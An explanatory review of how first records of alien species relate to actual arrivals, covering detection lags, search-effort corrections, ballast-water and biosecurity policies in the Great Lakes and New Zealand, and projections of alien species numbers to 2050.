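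A later test gives the idea some independent support. Seebens, Bacher and colleagues (2020), in *Projecting the continental accumulation of alien species through to 2050*, fitted several versions of the model to records up to 1950 and checked their predictions for 1950 to 2005. They scored each version by its error relative to that of predicting a constant number, so a score of 1 means no improvement. The two versions with a fixed pool did worst, with average scores of 0.90 and 0.88, while the best version, in which the pool could change, scored 0.78. These scores favour a changing pool, but even the best version was only moderately better than a constant. In that version's projections to 2050, totals level off for fishes and vascular plants on Pacific islands but keep rising for most other combinations of group and continent.

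## Why rising records need not mean rising arrivals

The curve fits and pool estimates all use the year of a first record as a stand-in for the year of arrival. But a species is recorded only after it has settled and somebody has noticed, identified and reported it. If more people start looking, records can rise while arrivals stay the same. This problem affects any count of reported events, including AI incidents. Solow and Costello (2004), in *Estimating the rate of species introductions from the discovery record*, concluded that a list of discoveries is not a direct proxy for introductions.

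Ecologists have often treated records of discoveries as records of arrivals. *Accelerating Invasion Rate in a Highly Invaded Estuary* (Cohen and Carlton 1998), for example, reported a "high and accelerating rate of invasion" in San Francisco Bay. Invasions could have been accelerating, but discoveries would probably have accelerated even if invasions had not.

### A steady stream that looks like a rising one

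Suppose that ten new alien species establish themselves in a country every year, starting in year 1. Suppose also that naturalists have a 2 per cent chance each year of finding any particular species that they have not found yet. Costello, Drake and Lodge (2007), in *Evaluating an invasive species policy*, use this rule for detection. If *p* is the yearly chance of detection, a species that arrived in year *u* gets its first record in year *t* with probability

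*p*(1 − *p*)^(*t*−*u*)

The bracketed part is the chance that everyone missed the species in all the earlier years. Summing over all arrival years gives the expected number of discoveries in year *t*, 10(1 − 0.98^*t*).

| Year | Arrivals that year | Discoveries that year | Total arrived | Total discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 6.4 | 500 | 188 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.7 | 1,000 | 575 |

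Discoveries are nearly five times as frequent in year 100 as in year 10, although neither the arrivals nor the search has changed. They increase because the backlog of undetected species grows, from few in the early years to 425 by the end of year 100. The average recording lag in this example is 49 years. Real lags also depend on population growth, as Costello and Solow pointed out in 2003, because a newly arrived species is rare and easy to miss.

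*A null model of temporal trends in biological invasion records* (Wonham and Pachepsky, 2006) compares a model of this general kind with real data. With constant introductions and a constant rate of success, the model predicts an exponentially rising record. Of 16 data sets from water and land, 12 were consistent with the model and 15 with an exponential curve. But versions of the model in which introductions or success varied could also produce exponential records, so the shape of the curve doesn't show whether either was constant, even in the 12 data sets that fit the model.

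Better searching has a larger effect. If the naturalists in the example double their yearly chance of detection to 4 per cent in year 101, discoveries jump from 8.7 to 17.4 a year, well above the ten species arriving. Thirty years later, discoveries are still at about 12 a year. An ecologist who saw only the records would probably report a surge of invasions followed by a gradual decline.

Constant arrivals and constant search can't explain everything, though. If the example runs from 1800 to 2014, about 26 per cent of discoveries date from 1970 or later, compared with 37 per cent in the 2017 database. Matching that share would require a yearly chance of detection of about one in 2,000, which would leave some 95 per cent of the species undiscovered in 2014. It is much more likely that arrivals, search effort or both have increased.

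### When arrivals fall and records don't

The lag can also make a successful policy look like a failure. Ships entering the North American Great Lakes used to discharge ballast water from foreign ports, along with the organisms living in it. The United States introduced voluntary mid-ocean exchange of this water in 1990 and made it compulsory in 1993. New alien animals were then discovered faster than before, and some analysts concluded that the policy had failed.

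Costello and colleagues tested that conclusion on 24 animal species discovered between 1959 and 2000. Their model scaled introductions to the number of ships and estimated the baseline rate, the yearly chance of detection, any fall in introductions per ship as the supply of new species ran down, and the effect of the policy. The best estimate was that the policy had increased introductions by 22 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a doubling of introductions to their complete elimination, so the data could not show whether the policy had helped or harmed. The estimated chance of detection was 66 per cent a year, with an interval from 1 to 100 per cent.

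Even if a policy had stopped all arrivals, new discoveries would have continued unless people had found every species in the year it arrived. In the worked example, if arrivals stop completely after year 100, naturalists still find 8.5 new species in year 101 and nearly six in year 120, and the running total keeps climbing from 575 towards 1,000. A rising total of records is therefore not proof that the total number of species present is still rising.

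In the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, countries agreed to at least halve, by 2030, the rate at which invasive species are introduced and establish themselves. *Invasion trends*, by McGeoch, Buba and colleagues, simulates such a success, with 20 species arriving every year for 75 years and then 10 a year for another 30. The search for these species begins 25 years late in one version, finds a steady 10 per cent of undetected species each year in another, and improves over time in a third. The halving is not clearly visible in the running total in any of the three.

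Yearly counts are more sensitive than totals to a change in arrivals, but they can also respond slowly. If arrivals in the worked example halve after year 100, yearly discoveries fall only from 8.7 to 8.0 in the first ten years and to 7.0 after thirty. A government using first records to check its 2030 target could easily conclude that it had made almost no progress, even if it had halved arrivals.

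### Estimating the arrivals behind the records

Solow and Costello's remedy was to model arrivals and detection together. The expected number of first records in year *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = Σ *μ*(*s*) × *P*(*s*, *t*)

where *μ*(*s*) is the number of species introduced in year *s*, *P*(*s*, *t*) is the chance that such a species gets its first record in year *t*, and the sum runs over all years up to *t*. Introductions follow an exponential curve, *μ*(*s*) = e^(*β*₀ + *β*₁*s*). The chance of detection can change with the calendar year, as search improves, and with the time since arrival, as the population grows. A computer then looks for the values that make the actual record most probable. If *β*₁ comes out positive, introductions were accelerating.

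The method is attractive because it needs only the list of first records, but it therefore has to infer search effort from the same records it is meant to explain. To do so, it assumes that introductions change exponentially and that search effort only ever moves in one direction. Neither assumption is safe over two centuries that include two world wars.

McGeoch and colleagues, who include Seebens, applied the method to first records of invasive plants between 1800 and 2000. Worldwide, introductions were still accelerating, but more slowly than the raw records were. The estimated rate of introductions was probably above the rate of new records in 1960 but below it in 2000, as would be expected if observers were catching up on a backlog. Introductions were accelerating in Australia, slowing in the United Kingdom, and roughly stable but slowing in Germany.

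Belmaker, Brokovich and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the rate of biological introductions*, used discoveries of native fishes to control for search effort in the record of Red Sea fishes that entered the eastern Mediterranean through the Suez Canal. When biologists first record a native fish in a sea, it has usually been there all along, so such discoveries mostly reflect how hard people are looking. This method and Solow and Costello's can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

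The most ambitious attempt to separate introductions from recording effort is by Bonnamour, Gippet and Bertelsmeier (2021), in *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation*. They used 7,918 first records of alien insects and 16,348 of alien plants from the First Records Database, covering 1750 to 2000. To measure effort, they used about half a million first records by country for native insects, and about as many for native plants, from an international archive of species sightings. They then estimated what the alien record would have looked like if introductions had been constant and only effort had varied.

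The simulated record was close to the real one, with a correlation of 0.94 for insects and 0.93 for plants. What effort left unexplained came in two waves:

| Period | Insects, compared with constant introductions | Plants, compared with constant introductions |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 143 per cent higher (1820–1870) | 39 per cent higher (1750–1870) |
| Roughly 1900–1960 | 19 per cent lower | 20 per cent lower |
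| 1970–2000 | 28 per cent higher | 22 per cent higher |

Bonnamour and colleagues conclude that invasions rose and fell with the openness of world trade rather than accelerating continuously. The correlations weaken the case for rising arrivals less than they seem to, because any two series that rise for two centuries will correlate strongly. The procedure also removes the effect of effort first and attributes only the remainder to arrivals. If effort and arrivals rose together, as they may well have, it attributes most of their shared rise to effort.

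The model may also set the chance of detection too low. It sets each year's chance as that year's share of all native first records from 1750 to 2000. The yearly chances therefore add up to one, which leaves a species present since 1750 with about a 37 per cent chance of still being unrecorded in 2000. If real observers did better than that, they would have left fewer species for later generations to find. Constant arrivals would then explain less of the late rise in records, and the second wave would be larger than 28 and 22 per cent.

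Bonnamour and colleagues discuss a bias in the other direction. Botanists have already found most of the world's plants, so they discover fewer native species even when they work as hard as ever. The model therefore underestimates recent effort and overstates the second wave for plants. This bias matters less for insects, because scientists have described only about a fifth of insect species. The plant analysis also leaves out the United States, New Zealand, Germany, Italy and Mexico, whose records were missing from the public file.

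In *Evaluating models for estimating introduction rates of alien species from discovery records*, Buba, Kiflawi and colleagues (2024) tested four models on artificial records with known introduction rates. The naive model, which assumes that people find every species immediately, usually did best when detection was high and failed when it was low. When detection rose and fell over time, as it probably does in most real cases, outside data on search effort improved the estimates substantially. The accuracy of all four models depended heavily on the length of the record and the number of species found each year, so estimates are likely to be less reliable for small countries and for short series like the one from the Great Lakes.

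### Why the latest years look empty

Late reporting, by contrast, makes the most recent counts too low. A find takes time to reach a journal, then a national list, then an international database. Suppose that naturalists find 100 alien species every year and that a fifth of the finds still missing from the database enter it each year. At the end of 2014 the database would hold 96 of the finds from 2000, 67 of those from 2010 and only 20 of those from 2014. A graph of these counts would fall steeply even though the number of finds each year had stayed the same.

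This is why Seebens and colleagues ended their 2017 trend analysis at 2000, and why the model behind the 2050 projection includes a correction for the lag. But if border controls had started to work in 2005, an analysis ending in 2000 would not show it. The cut-off also deals only with delays between finding a species and entering it in the database. A species that arrived in 1990 but is first noticed in 2030 will be recorded under 2030, whatever end date the analysis uses.

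### Where the observers are

Search effort varies between places as well as over time. For the 2025 assessment, Seebens and colleagues mapped the number of studies for each region and found that the regions with the most studies were also the hotspots of alien species. They could not say how much of this pattern reflects real differences in species numbers. Rich trading countries probably receive more species, but they also employ more biologists, who may choose to work where invasions are most obvious.

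Africa is the clearest case of records depending on search effort. The assessment lists between 4,510 and 5,961 established alien species there, against at least 11,486 in Europe and Central Asia, but within Africa only South Africa has detailed information on its alien plants. Africa's list of alien fungi has 122 species, and the true number is probably much higher. New detections of alien fungi that attack plants have fallen in Africa since the 1980s while rising elsewhere. Seebens and colleagues think this reflects a lack of research. Changes in search effort can therefore make records fall or rise without a matching change in arrivals.

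The gaps between kinds of organism are even wider. The assessment lists more than 13,000 alien plants but only 38 alien bacteria and protozoans for the whole world, which can't be a reliable count. In South Africa, biologists had reported only four alien marine species before 1900, although several others had probably arrived long before then.

Most studies date from recent decades, so the worldwide trend includes regions and organisms that biologists have only recently begun to examine. If coverage had stayed equally uneven over time, it would have distorted comparisons between regions but left the trend within each region roughly intact.

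### What search effort alone would struggle to produce

Mammals are the best evidence that trends in first records can reflect trends in arrivals. They are easier to spot than smaller organisms, so the backlog of undetected species should be small. Their first-record rate has fallen since about 1950, even though search was presumably improving, which is hard to explain unless fewer species were arriving.

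Birds provide the most useful evidence that rising records can reflect rising arrivals. People notice birds, too, yet their first-record rate kept rising to 2000. If more birdwatchers alone explained that rise, one would expect a similar effect in mammals. But more than 90 per cent of the bird records come from a single compilation, the Global Avian Invasions Atlas, so any unevenness in its sources would affect the whole trend.

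Plant records climbed in the nineteenth century and insect records after 1950. A general increase in search would not explain this difference, but botanists and entomologists becoming more active at different times could. The dips in records during the world wars are also ambiguous, because wars interrupt both shipping and fieldwork. The correlation between records and imports is weak evidence, since countries that grow richer tend to buy more foreign goods and pay for more research.

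Studies that allow for search effort and still find a difference give stronger support. After Bonnamour and colleagues removed the effect of native discoveries, insects and plants showed similar ups and downs, with a correlation of 0.81. The calculation used two separate sets of native records, so an error in only one could not easily produce the match, although an error common to the whole archive could. *Analysis of Red Sea fish species' introductions into the Mediterranean* (2016) attributes the different trends among groups of fishes to changes in introduction rather than detection. The conference abstract *Marine invasion rates across the tree of life* reports that, after a correction for search effort, fishes, bivalves and algae have fast and rising invasion rates, while sponges, ascidians (sea squirts) and echinoderms (such as starfish and sea urchins) have low and constant ones.

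Some evidence for the sceptical side is weak too. *Spatio‐temporal dynamics of exotic fish species in the Mediterranean Sea* reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 between the cumulative number of exotic fish species and the cumulative number of sightings, depending on the route by which the fish arrived. These are rank correlations, which measure whether two series rise together, and a running total can never fall. Two running totals would correlate strongly even if they had nothing to do with each other. The sudden increase in sightings in the 1990s is better evidence that attention changed, and it fits the warning by Azzurro, Maynou and colleagues (2016), in *Lag times in Lessepsian fish invasion*, that people's varying ability to perceive an invasion can confuse its timing. (Lessepsian species are those that cross the Suez Canal, after its builder, Ferdinand de Lesseps.)

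In the 2017 paper, Seebens and colleagues expected that shorter recording lags would not change the order of events within any group. That now looks too confident for plants and insects, because the correction by Bonnamour and colleagues turns a long rise into two waves. Their analysis disagrees with the one by McGeoch and colleagues about the nineteenth century, where the exponential curve used in the latter can't show a wave. Both analyses find that plant introductions were higher at the end of the twentieth century than in its middle, and that the raw records exaggerate the increase. A real rise after about 1960 therefore seems likely for plants and insects, but it could be a good deal smaller than the graphs of first records suggest.

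Nobody can tell from first records alone how much of the rise comes from greater search effort. McGeoch and colleagues found no comparable national data on that effort, and they ask governments to start logging hectares surveyed, inspections of high-risk sites, volume of cargo checked, and hours spent looking for a particular species. These logs would cost little compared with the surveys, but they wouldn't show how hard people were looking in 1950.

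## What drives new arrivals, and where the rate has fallen

Even after allowing for greater search effort, people seem to have introduced more plants and insects in the late twentieth century than in the middle of it. People import some alien species deliberately, while others arrive unnoticed with goods, ships and soil. Governments can ban deliberate imports more easily than they can stop accidental arrivals. In a few places the rate of new arrivals has fallen, and these cases are the best available test of whether growing trade makes a rising rate inevitable.

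### Settlers and their plants

Between 1500 and 1800, European explorers and settlers released mammals, birds and plants all over the world. Releases became more organised in the nineteenth century. After 1860, enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand founded acclimatisation societies, which imported and released foreign animals and plants to enrich the local wildlife. The Wardian case, a portable greenhouse dating from 1829, kept plants alive on long sea voyages, and new botanic gardens provided places to grow them. Seebens and colleagues partly attribute the steep rise in plant records in North America and Oceania during that century to these developments. Their evidence is mainly that the dates match.

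New Zealand's European population grew from about 2,000 in 1840 to 770,000 in 1900, and the number of alien plant species rose with it. Today about half of the vascular plant species growing wild in the country are alien. Until about 1950, most of the alien plants that established there had arrived as contaminants, such as weed seeds in grain or in soil stuck to equipment. After that, garden escapes became the main source.

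### Imports and first records

Seebens and colleagues compared first-record rates from 1870 to 2000 with the value of the goods that the same countries imported each year. For groups that mostly travel by accident, such as insects, molluscs, crustaceans and algae, the correlation coefficients were all above 0.71, which means that the fitted curves accounted for more than half of the variation between years. The correlation was weaker for birds and reptiles. When the team tied introductions to world imports in its simulation, the simulated records rose steeply after 1950, as the real ones did for algae and most invertebrates.

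This evidence does not measure the effect of trade, because imports and first records both rose for most of the period, and search effort probably did too. The trade data also grew from 27 countries in 1870 to 185 in 2000, which probably explains part of the rise in the yearly totals of both imports and records. Inflation is less of a concern, since adjusting for it made little difference.

Comparing Hawaii with New Caledonia gives a rough indication of how trade affects arrivals. According to *New data on the aphid (Hemiptera, Aphididae) fauna of New Caledonia*, the two archipelagos have similar climates and neither has native aphids. New Caledonia, however, lay off the main trade routes until recently. Hawaii gained about 0.82 alien aphid species a year between 1910 and 2012, four times New Caledonia's average of 0.20 since 1853. This fits the idea that traffic brings species, but the two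 periods differ, and Hawaii may also have had more entomologists to record them.

### Two waves of globalisation

World trade did not grow steadily, which gives researchers another way to test its influence on the arrival of alien species. Economists describe two waves of globalisation. Steamships and railways drove the first, which lasted from about 1820 until the First World War. Protectionism after the Great Depression kept trade low, and the second wave began around 1960.

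Bonnamour and colleagues tested whether invasions followed the same pattern. They compared the part of the insect and plant records that search effort could not explain with world trade openness for each year from 1827 to 2000. World trade openness is the sum of all countries' imports and exports divided by the sum of their gross domestic products. The correlation was 0.65 for insects and 0.75 for plants. World trade and gross domestic product predicted the pattern less well.

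The correlation is with how fast openness was changing, not with its level. A decade in which trade grows from 10 to 15 per cent of world output counts the same as one in which it grows from 40 to 45 per cent, and a decade in which it stays at 45 per cent counts as zero. Taken literally, this would mean that introductions fall back once trade stops growing faster than the economy, even if ports stay just as busy. One possible reason is that a new trade route brings many new species at first and fewer once the common ones have arrived. The pool estimates based on emerging alien species also support this explanation, but a correlation between two worldwide series can't confirm it.

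Plant invasions were already increasing sharply in the late eighteenth century, before the first wave, probably because people were carrying ornamental and food plants and because seeds survive slow voyages. Faster ships would have helped insects more. There are few insect records from before 1820, though, so their earlier history is uncertain.

The method also accounts for the world wars better than a simple comparison with trade does, because it measures search effort by discoveries of native species, which should also fall when war halts fieldwork.

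The evidence is still weaker than the reported significance levels (*p* below 0.001) suggest. They were calculated as if each year were independent evidence, but neighbouring years in such series are much alike, so the study in effect has two rises with one trough between them. Because it uses only global figures, it also can't show whether the countries that opened their trade were the ones that received the new species.

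### When people stop wanting a species

Seebens and colleagues attribute the fall in mammal records since about 1950 mostly to people releasing fewer mammals on purpose, for example as game or for the fur industry. Acclimatisation societies lost public and scientific support during the twentieth century, and governments tightened the rules for animal farms, which probably reduced escapes.

The effects of changing taste and changing law are hard to separate because both reduce deliberate introductions. A shrinking pool of candidate species fits the data less well as an explanation, because the share of mammal records that involve species not previously recorded as alien anywhere has stayed roughly constant for 150 years.

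Freshwater fish in South Africa, where introductions fell after the 1950s, may be similar. In both cases, someone had to decide to bring the animals in, so a change of mind or a ban could stop the introductions.

### New Zealand's plants and fungi

New Zealand's Biosecurity Act of 1993 is the best-known case of a law that appears to have reduced the rate of new arrivals. Seebens and colleagues call it the most comprehensive and stringent national law of its kind then in force. They report that first records of alien plants in New Zealand clearly dropped in the 1990s, and think this probably reflects the country's list of permitted species. Importers must put any plant not on the list through a full risk assessment before bringing it in.

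The dates make this explanation doubtful. Parliament passed the companion law on deliberate introductions in 1996, and the list covers plants believed to have been in the country before 29 July 1998. A plant that first grew wild in 1995 had entered under the older rules, possibly long before, since some garden plants in New Zealand took up to a century to escape. As many as 14 new plant species a year were still establishing there at the end of the 1990s. Missing records could also explain part of the drop. A national checklist from 1940 left out up to 55 per cent of the alien plants that botanists now think were present then.

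Since then, deliberate introductions of potentially invasive plants to New Zealand have fallen to historically low levels, so the law seems to have worked at the border. Its effect on plants in the wild may take decades to appear.

New Zealand's fungi provide stronger evidence, because industries in the same country took different precautions at the same time. Sikes, Bufford and colleagues (2018), in *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens*, used 6,691 records of fungi found on 131 economically important plants between 1881 and 2012. They estimated when 466 disease-causing species arrived, using the number of records made each year to measure search effort.

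Across all the plants, the estimated arrival rate rose with imports until about 1980 and then levelled off, although imports kept growing. Arrivals on pasture plants and crops began to fall around the 1960s and 1970s while imports in both sectors rose, but arrivals on forestry trees increased while forestry imports declined. Arrivals on fruit trees held steady or increased slightly.

Most crops and pasture plants enter New Zealand as seed. The country set up a plant quarantine service in 1952 and a unified port inspection service in 1962. In 1967 it joined an international seed certification scheme, which probably improved control of seed-borne diseases but did not include fruit trees. Inspectors began checking timber in 1949 but looked mainly for insects and other invertebrates.

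Sikes and colleagues think it unlikely that New Zealand is running out of new crop diseases, since only about a third of the world's pests and diseases of crops grown there have reached the country. Poor detection doesn't seem to explain the fall either, because they estimate that researchers have already found about 90 per cent of the fungi that have arrived. Forestry trees are a weaker comparison than they first appear. Surveys of them started later and peaked in the 2000s, so part of the apparent rise in their diseases could be surveys catching up with earlier arrivals. The link to biosecurity rests on timing, as the study didn't measure how much each industry spent.

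New Zealand introduced X-ray machines and detector dogs at its airports in 1996, some decades after arrivals of new fungal diseases on crops and pasture had begun to fall. Sikes and colleagues conclude that other measures were responsible for the decline. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* cites them but links the decline to stricter border controls, including these, which goes further than the evidence allows.

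### Forest insects in the United States

The Plant Quarantine Act of 1912 let the United States government restrict plant imports. Seebens and colleagues write that the rate of new alien insects then fell for certain feeding guilds (groups of insects that eat the same part of a plant), and that the Act was a likely cause. They don't give the size of the decrease.

The total for forest insects shows no such fall. Aukema, McCullough and colleagues (2010) found in *Historical Accumulation of Nonindigenous Forest Pests in the Continental United States* that about 2.5 newly established species were detected each year between 1860 and 2006, a roughly constant rate despite the enormous growth in trade. The Act may have prevented an increase, but the rate could also have stayed flat because the species most easily transported had already arrived.

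The mix of species has also changed. Detections of insects that feed on wood or phloem, the living tissue under the bark, have increased markedly in recent years, and these insects are often more damaging than expected. They can travel inside crates and pallets, which rules about live plants do not cover.

### Ballast water in the Great Lakes

The Great Lakes are the clearest case of people reducing the rate of new arrivals. Between 1959 and 2006, observers found a new alien species there every six to seven months on average, and nearly two thirds of them had come in ships' ballast water. From 1993, ships had to exchange this water in mid-ocean, on the reasoning that salt would kill freshwater organisms and that marine ones could not breed in the lakes.

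Ships that declared no ballast on board were exempt, and they made up most of the ships entering from the ocean. Their tanks still held an average of 47 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment, with living animals in them. After unloading, such a ship would take on lake water for stability, which mixed with what was left in the tanks, and later discharge the mixture at another port. Canada in 2006 and the United States in 2008 began requiring all transoceanic ships, including these, to flush their tanks with seawater, and inspectors checked every ship.

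Anthony Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac compared three 13-year periods. Ricciardi describes the results in *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, published in The Conversation.

| Period | Ballast rules | New alien species found |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | None | 19 |
| 1994–2006 | Seawater exchange, with the exemption | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | Exchange and flushing for all transoceanic ships | 4 |

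Arrivals fell by about 85 per cent, from 26 to 4. If arrivals were independent and the true rate had not changed, the chance of four or fewer of those 30 species arriving in the later period would be about 3 in 100,000. The earlier rise from 19 to 26 could easily be luck, since under the same assumptions a rise at least that large would happen nearly one time in five.

Sturtevant, Mason and colleagues (2019), in *Recent history of nonindigenous species in the Laurentian Great Lakes*, used a different list of species and somewhat different periods but got a similar result. They found 1.68 new species a year in the 25 years before 1993, 1.61 from then until 2006, and 0.27 afterwards. None of the three species in the last period appeared to have come in ballast water. Sturtevant and colleagues are only "cautiously optimistic" about the rules, partly because they had not examined recent changes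 in ship traffic. Ricciardi says that he and MacIsaac accounted for traffic, water temperature and search effort, and that none of these could explain any of the decline.

Recording lags alone can't easily explain 13 busy years of discoveries followed by a sudden drop. Sturtevant and colleagues also raise the possibility that the 1993 rule had worked all along and that discoveries continued only because of such lags. If the rule had stopped every arrival, and naturalists had a 2 per cent chance each year of finding any given species already present, then after finding 26 species in the first 13 years they should have found about 20 more in the next 13, but they found four. With a higher chance of detection, fewer species would have been left to find after 2006, but discoveries should then have dwindled well before that year. An exhausted species pool can't easily explain the sudden drop either,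 because a pool usually runs down gradually.

The rate has stayed low since then. According to the *State of the Great Lakes 2025 Report* (2026), no new species suspected of arriving in ballast water has become established since 2006. Four species of zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) became established between 2014 and 2023, but all are thought to have come by other routes. The report still rates the impact of invasive species as poor because the earlier arrivals remain in the lakes.

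### European seas

There has been no comparable fall for fishes in Europe, where first records rose up to 2000, perhaps partly because of the Suez Canal. Import permits and ballast water rules do not stop fish that swim through a canal.

Ballast water is an easier part of the problem to address. Since 8 September 2024, ships on international voyages have had to meet a limit on the number of living organisms in the ballast water they discharge, as *Effectiveness of ballast water management systems in the Great Lakes* explains. Because new species are recorded some time after they arrive, it is too early to expect much effect on first records from European ports.

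Cleaner ballast tanks may not be enough to reduce new arrivals if shipping grows. In *Evaluating the combined effects of ballast water management and trade dynamics* (2017), Carney, Minton and colleagues note that exchanging ballast water in the open ocean replaces an estimated 96 to 100 per cent of a tank's water, but that nobody had worked out how this affected the total supply of organisms over time. That total also depends on how many ships arrive and how much water they discharge.

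### Permitted lists and banned lists

Most countries with comprehensive rules on deliberate imports use lists of banned species, so anything not on the list may enter. Such a list protects only against species already recognised as harmful that the government has agreed to add. The European Union's list originally had only 37 entries and left out many important invaders, partly because all member countries had to agree to each one. Even a perfect record of past invasions would omit emerging alien species. Seebens and colleagues add that many recent arrivals caused no known problems in their native countries or were unknown to science.

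Under a permitted list, a new species is barred unless the importer shows that it is acceptably safe. New Zealand's list has about 27,000 plant species. Growers there complain that assessments are slow and expensive, and that the list omits about a third of the alien plants thought to be in the country already. To get around the omissions, they have to find old catalogues proving that a plant was there before 1998. Some people smuggled plants instead, and in 2001 inspectors made as many as 5,800 seizures of undeclared bulbs and live plants. Seizures fell after the government introduced instant fines and better inspection.

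The permitted list also includes whatever was already in the country when the list began. Gardeners in New Zealand can legally grow more than 30,000 kinds of plant, and nobody knows how many of them will escape. The country therefore bans the sale and propagation of 152 plants. These bans cover only 37 per cent of the invasive plants known to have come from gardens, partly because some of the others are too valuable to the nursery trade.

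On balance, a permitted list looks better than a banned list for deliberate imports, because it keeps out species we know little about. But the evidence that it lowers first-record rates comes mainly from one remote island country, which spent more than 137 million US dollars on biosecurity in 2014. A permitted list also does nothing to stop species that arrive by accident.

### Why some controls worked

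For accidental arrivals, the successful rules applied to the ship or the cargo, so they worked without anyone having to recognise the species. Seawater kills most freshwater animals, including those that biologists have never described. The earlier ballast rule for the Great Lakes was sound in principle but exempted most ships, which shows how much coverage matters.

| Pathway | What the rules covered | New arrivals |
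|---|---|---|
| Ballast water, Great Lakes, 1993–2006 | Ships that declared ballast | Little change |
| Ballast water, Great Lakes, after 2006 | Every transoceanic ship | None known |
| Crop and pasture seed, New Zealand | Quarantine, and certified seed from 1967 | Fungal diseases of these plants falling since the 1960s and 1970s |
| Wood packaging, New Zealand | International standard from 2002, not used for all transport | Fungal diseases of forestry trees rising |
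| Suez Canal | No barrier to swimming fish | Alien fishes in Europe rising up to 2000 |

The rows are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that control works where traffic passes through a few points, the treatment works on nearly everything, and inspectors can check it. The Great Lakes met all three conditions, with ocean-going ships entering by a single seaway. Live plants and packaging enter through many ports in many forms. Seeds should be easier to control. But *Poles Apart*, a comparison of alien wasps, bees and ants in New Zealand and Europe, reports that the seed trade seems to have received little attention, even though alien seed-attacking wasps have repeatedly become established in Europe.

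Preventing arrivals in ballast water leaves other routes open, such as fish farms. The tench, a European fish brought illegally to a Quebec fish farm in the mid-1980s, is now spreading in the St Lawrence River, and grass carp from fish farms in the southern United States are breeding in tributaries of Lake Erie.

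## Projections of alien species numbers to 2050

The Great Lakes and New Zealand's seed trade show that strict controls can reduce the number of new arrivals, but most of the world's traffic has no controls as strict. Seebens and colleagues estimated how many alien species each continent would have in 2050 if past trends continued. Their projection, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021, was the first to cover several groups of organisms on every continent except Antarctica. People often misread its best-known figure, an average rise of 36 per cent between 2005 and 2050.

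### Five steps from old records to future ones

The team used 45,531 first records, up to 2005, of 15,628 established species and analyzed each combination of seven groups of organisms and eight continents separately. Within each combination, it picked out the emerging alien species, meaning those recorded as alien on that continent for the first time, so the yellow-legged hornet's first record in France counts but its later one in Germany does not.

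The team first moved every record to an earlier year to allow for the recording lag. Nobody has measured the lag over five centuries, so the team assumed that it shrank from at most 100 years in 1500 to 5 years in 2005 as people searched harder. If it shrank by the same percentage every year, it was about 17 years in 1800 and 7 in 1940. Seven years looks too short, at least for New Zealand, where the 1940 checklist missed many of the alien plants already present. The correction makes the recent rise in records less steep, so the team regards its projections as conservative. A longer lag would probably have flattened the rise further.

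The team then counted the records in 5-year intervals. They also tried intervals of 1, 3, 10 and 15 years. With 1-year intervals, many series had too little variation for the model to work, and with 15-year intervals they had too few points.

In the third step, the team estimated the candidate species pool for each combination of group and continent with the method from its 2018 follow-up, adjusting the pool's size until random draws matched the real record. The draws favor common species over rare ones, and the pool can grow or shrink over time along three straight segments. The pools ranged from about 800 species for mammals to more than 100,000 for arthropods (in this study, insects, spiders and their relatives, but not crustaceans). They grew in nearly every combination, most strongly since the early twentieth century.

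The fourth step extends both the pool and the first-record rate to 2050. The pool continues along its last straight segment. For the rate, the team fitted the five curves from the 2017 paper plus a power law and compared them by AIC, a score that penalises flexible curves. The team treated curves within 5 points of each other as equally good and chose the simplest, whereas the 2017 paper chose the curve with the lowest score. In a series of forty points, a curve with one extra constant now has to reduce the squared errors by about 16 per cent to be chosen, up from 5 per cent. The team also accepted a hump-shaped curve only if the rate had been falling between 1985 and 2005.

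In the fifth step, the model keeps drawing species from the pool until 2050. The database doesn't hold every established species, so the team scaled up the results for plants, birds and fishes to match published lists for 2005. The adjustment was small for European plants, since the database already held 94 per cent of the known species. It held only 26 per cent of Africa's known plant species, so the African plant numbers rose nearly fourfold. Scaling changes the number of species much more than the percentage increase. No comparable lists existed for mammals or invertebrates.

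The team ran all five steps 100 times for each combination, because the first and third involve chance. Only 38 of the 56 combinations had enough data for a projection.

### Predicting 1950 to 2005

When the team fitted the model to records up to 1950 and tested it on 1950 to 2005, it scored the predictions by their relative absolute error:

RAE = Σ |observed − predicted| / Σ |observed − constant|

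A perfect prediction scores 0, and one only as accurate as the constant scores 1. The constant is usually defined as the average of the observed values, which nobody could have known in 1950, so it is harder to beat than it sounds.

The best version scored 0.78 on average, so its error was 22 per cent smaller than the constant's. Two fifths of its simulations scored below 0.75, compared with 16 per cent for a version with a fixed pool. Predictions were good (scores below 0.5) for Europe and for vascular plants, and to some extent for arthropods. For mammals and birds, scores were often between 0.75 and 1.

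The team describes the winning version as the one in which both the pool and the first-record rate could change in future. But a simpler version, with a changing pool and a future rate held at the average of the previous fifty years, also scored 0.78. The test therefore supports a changing pool but gives almost no reason to prefer a rising rate to a flat one. The choice matters for 2050 because a rate that grows by 2 per cent a year for 45 years produces about 60 per cent more records than a constant rate.

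The scores probably also overstate the model's accuracy a little. The team chose the version of the model that best predicted 1950 to 2005, then reported its performance on that same period. A second test period would have been better, but the records ended in 2005, so there was little data left to set aside for one.

The team dropped combinations that scored worse than 1, except those for mammals. Mammal records rose until about 1950 and then fell, and no method that extends the trend up to 1950 can predict that fall. Keeping mammals makes sense because by 2005 the data included more than fifty years of decline. But the failure to predict the decline suggests that the model, if used today, would also miss the next turning point, whatever group it comes in.

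### Which groups and continents gain most

The projected totals follow roughly three patterns. Totals for many groups in Europe rise steeply, while others, such as the total for arthropods in Australasia, rise slowly. On Pacific islands, the totals for vascular plants and fishes level off, with plants gaining 1 per cent in 45 years and fishes gaining nothing.

New alien species are projected to arrive faster from 2005 to 2050 than from 1960 to 2005 among arthropods worldwide and among birds, and more slowly among mammals and fishes. Europe is the only continent where the rate increases in every group except mammals. In Australasia it slows in every group. The largest relative increase in species numbers is 117 per cent, for arthropods in Temperate Asia. Trends are similar on islands and mainlands, although numbers tend to rise more steeply on mainlands.

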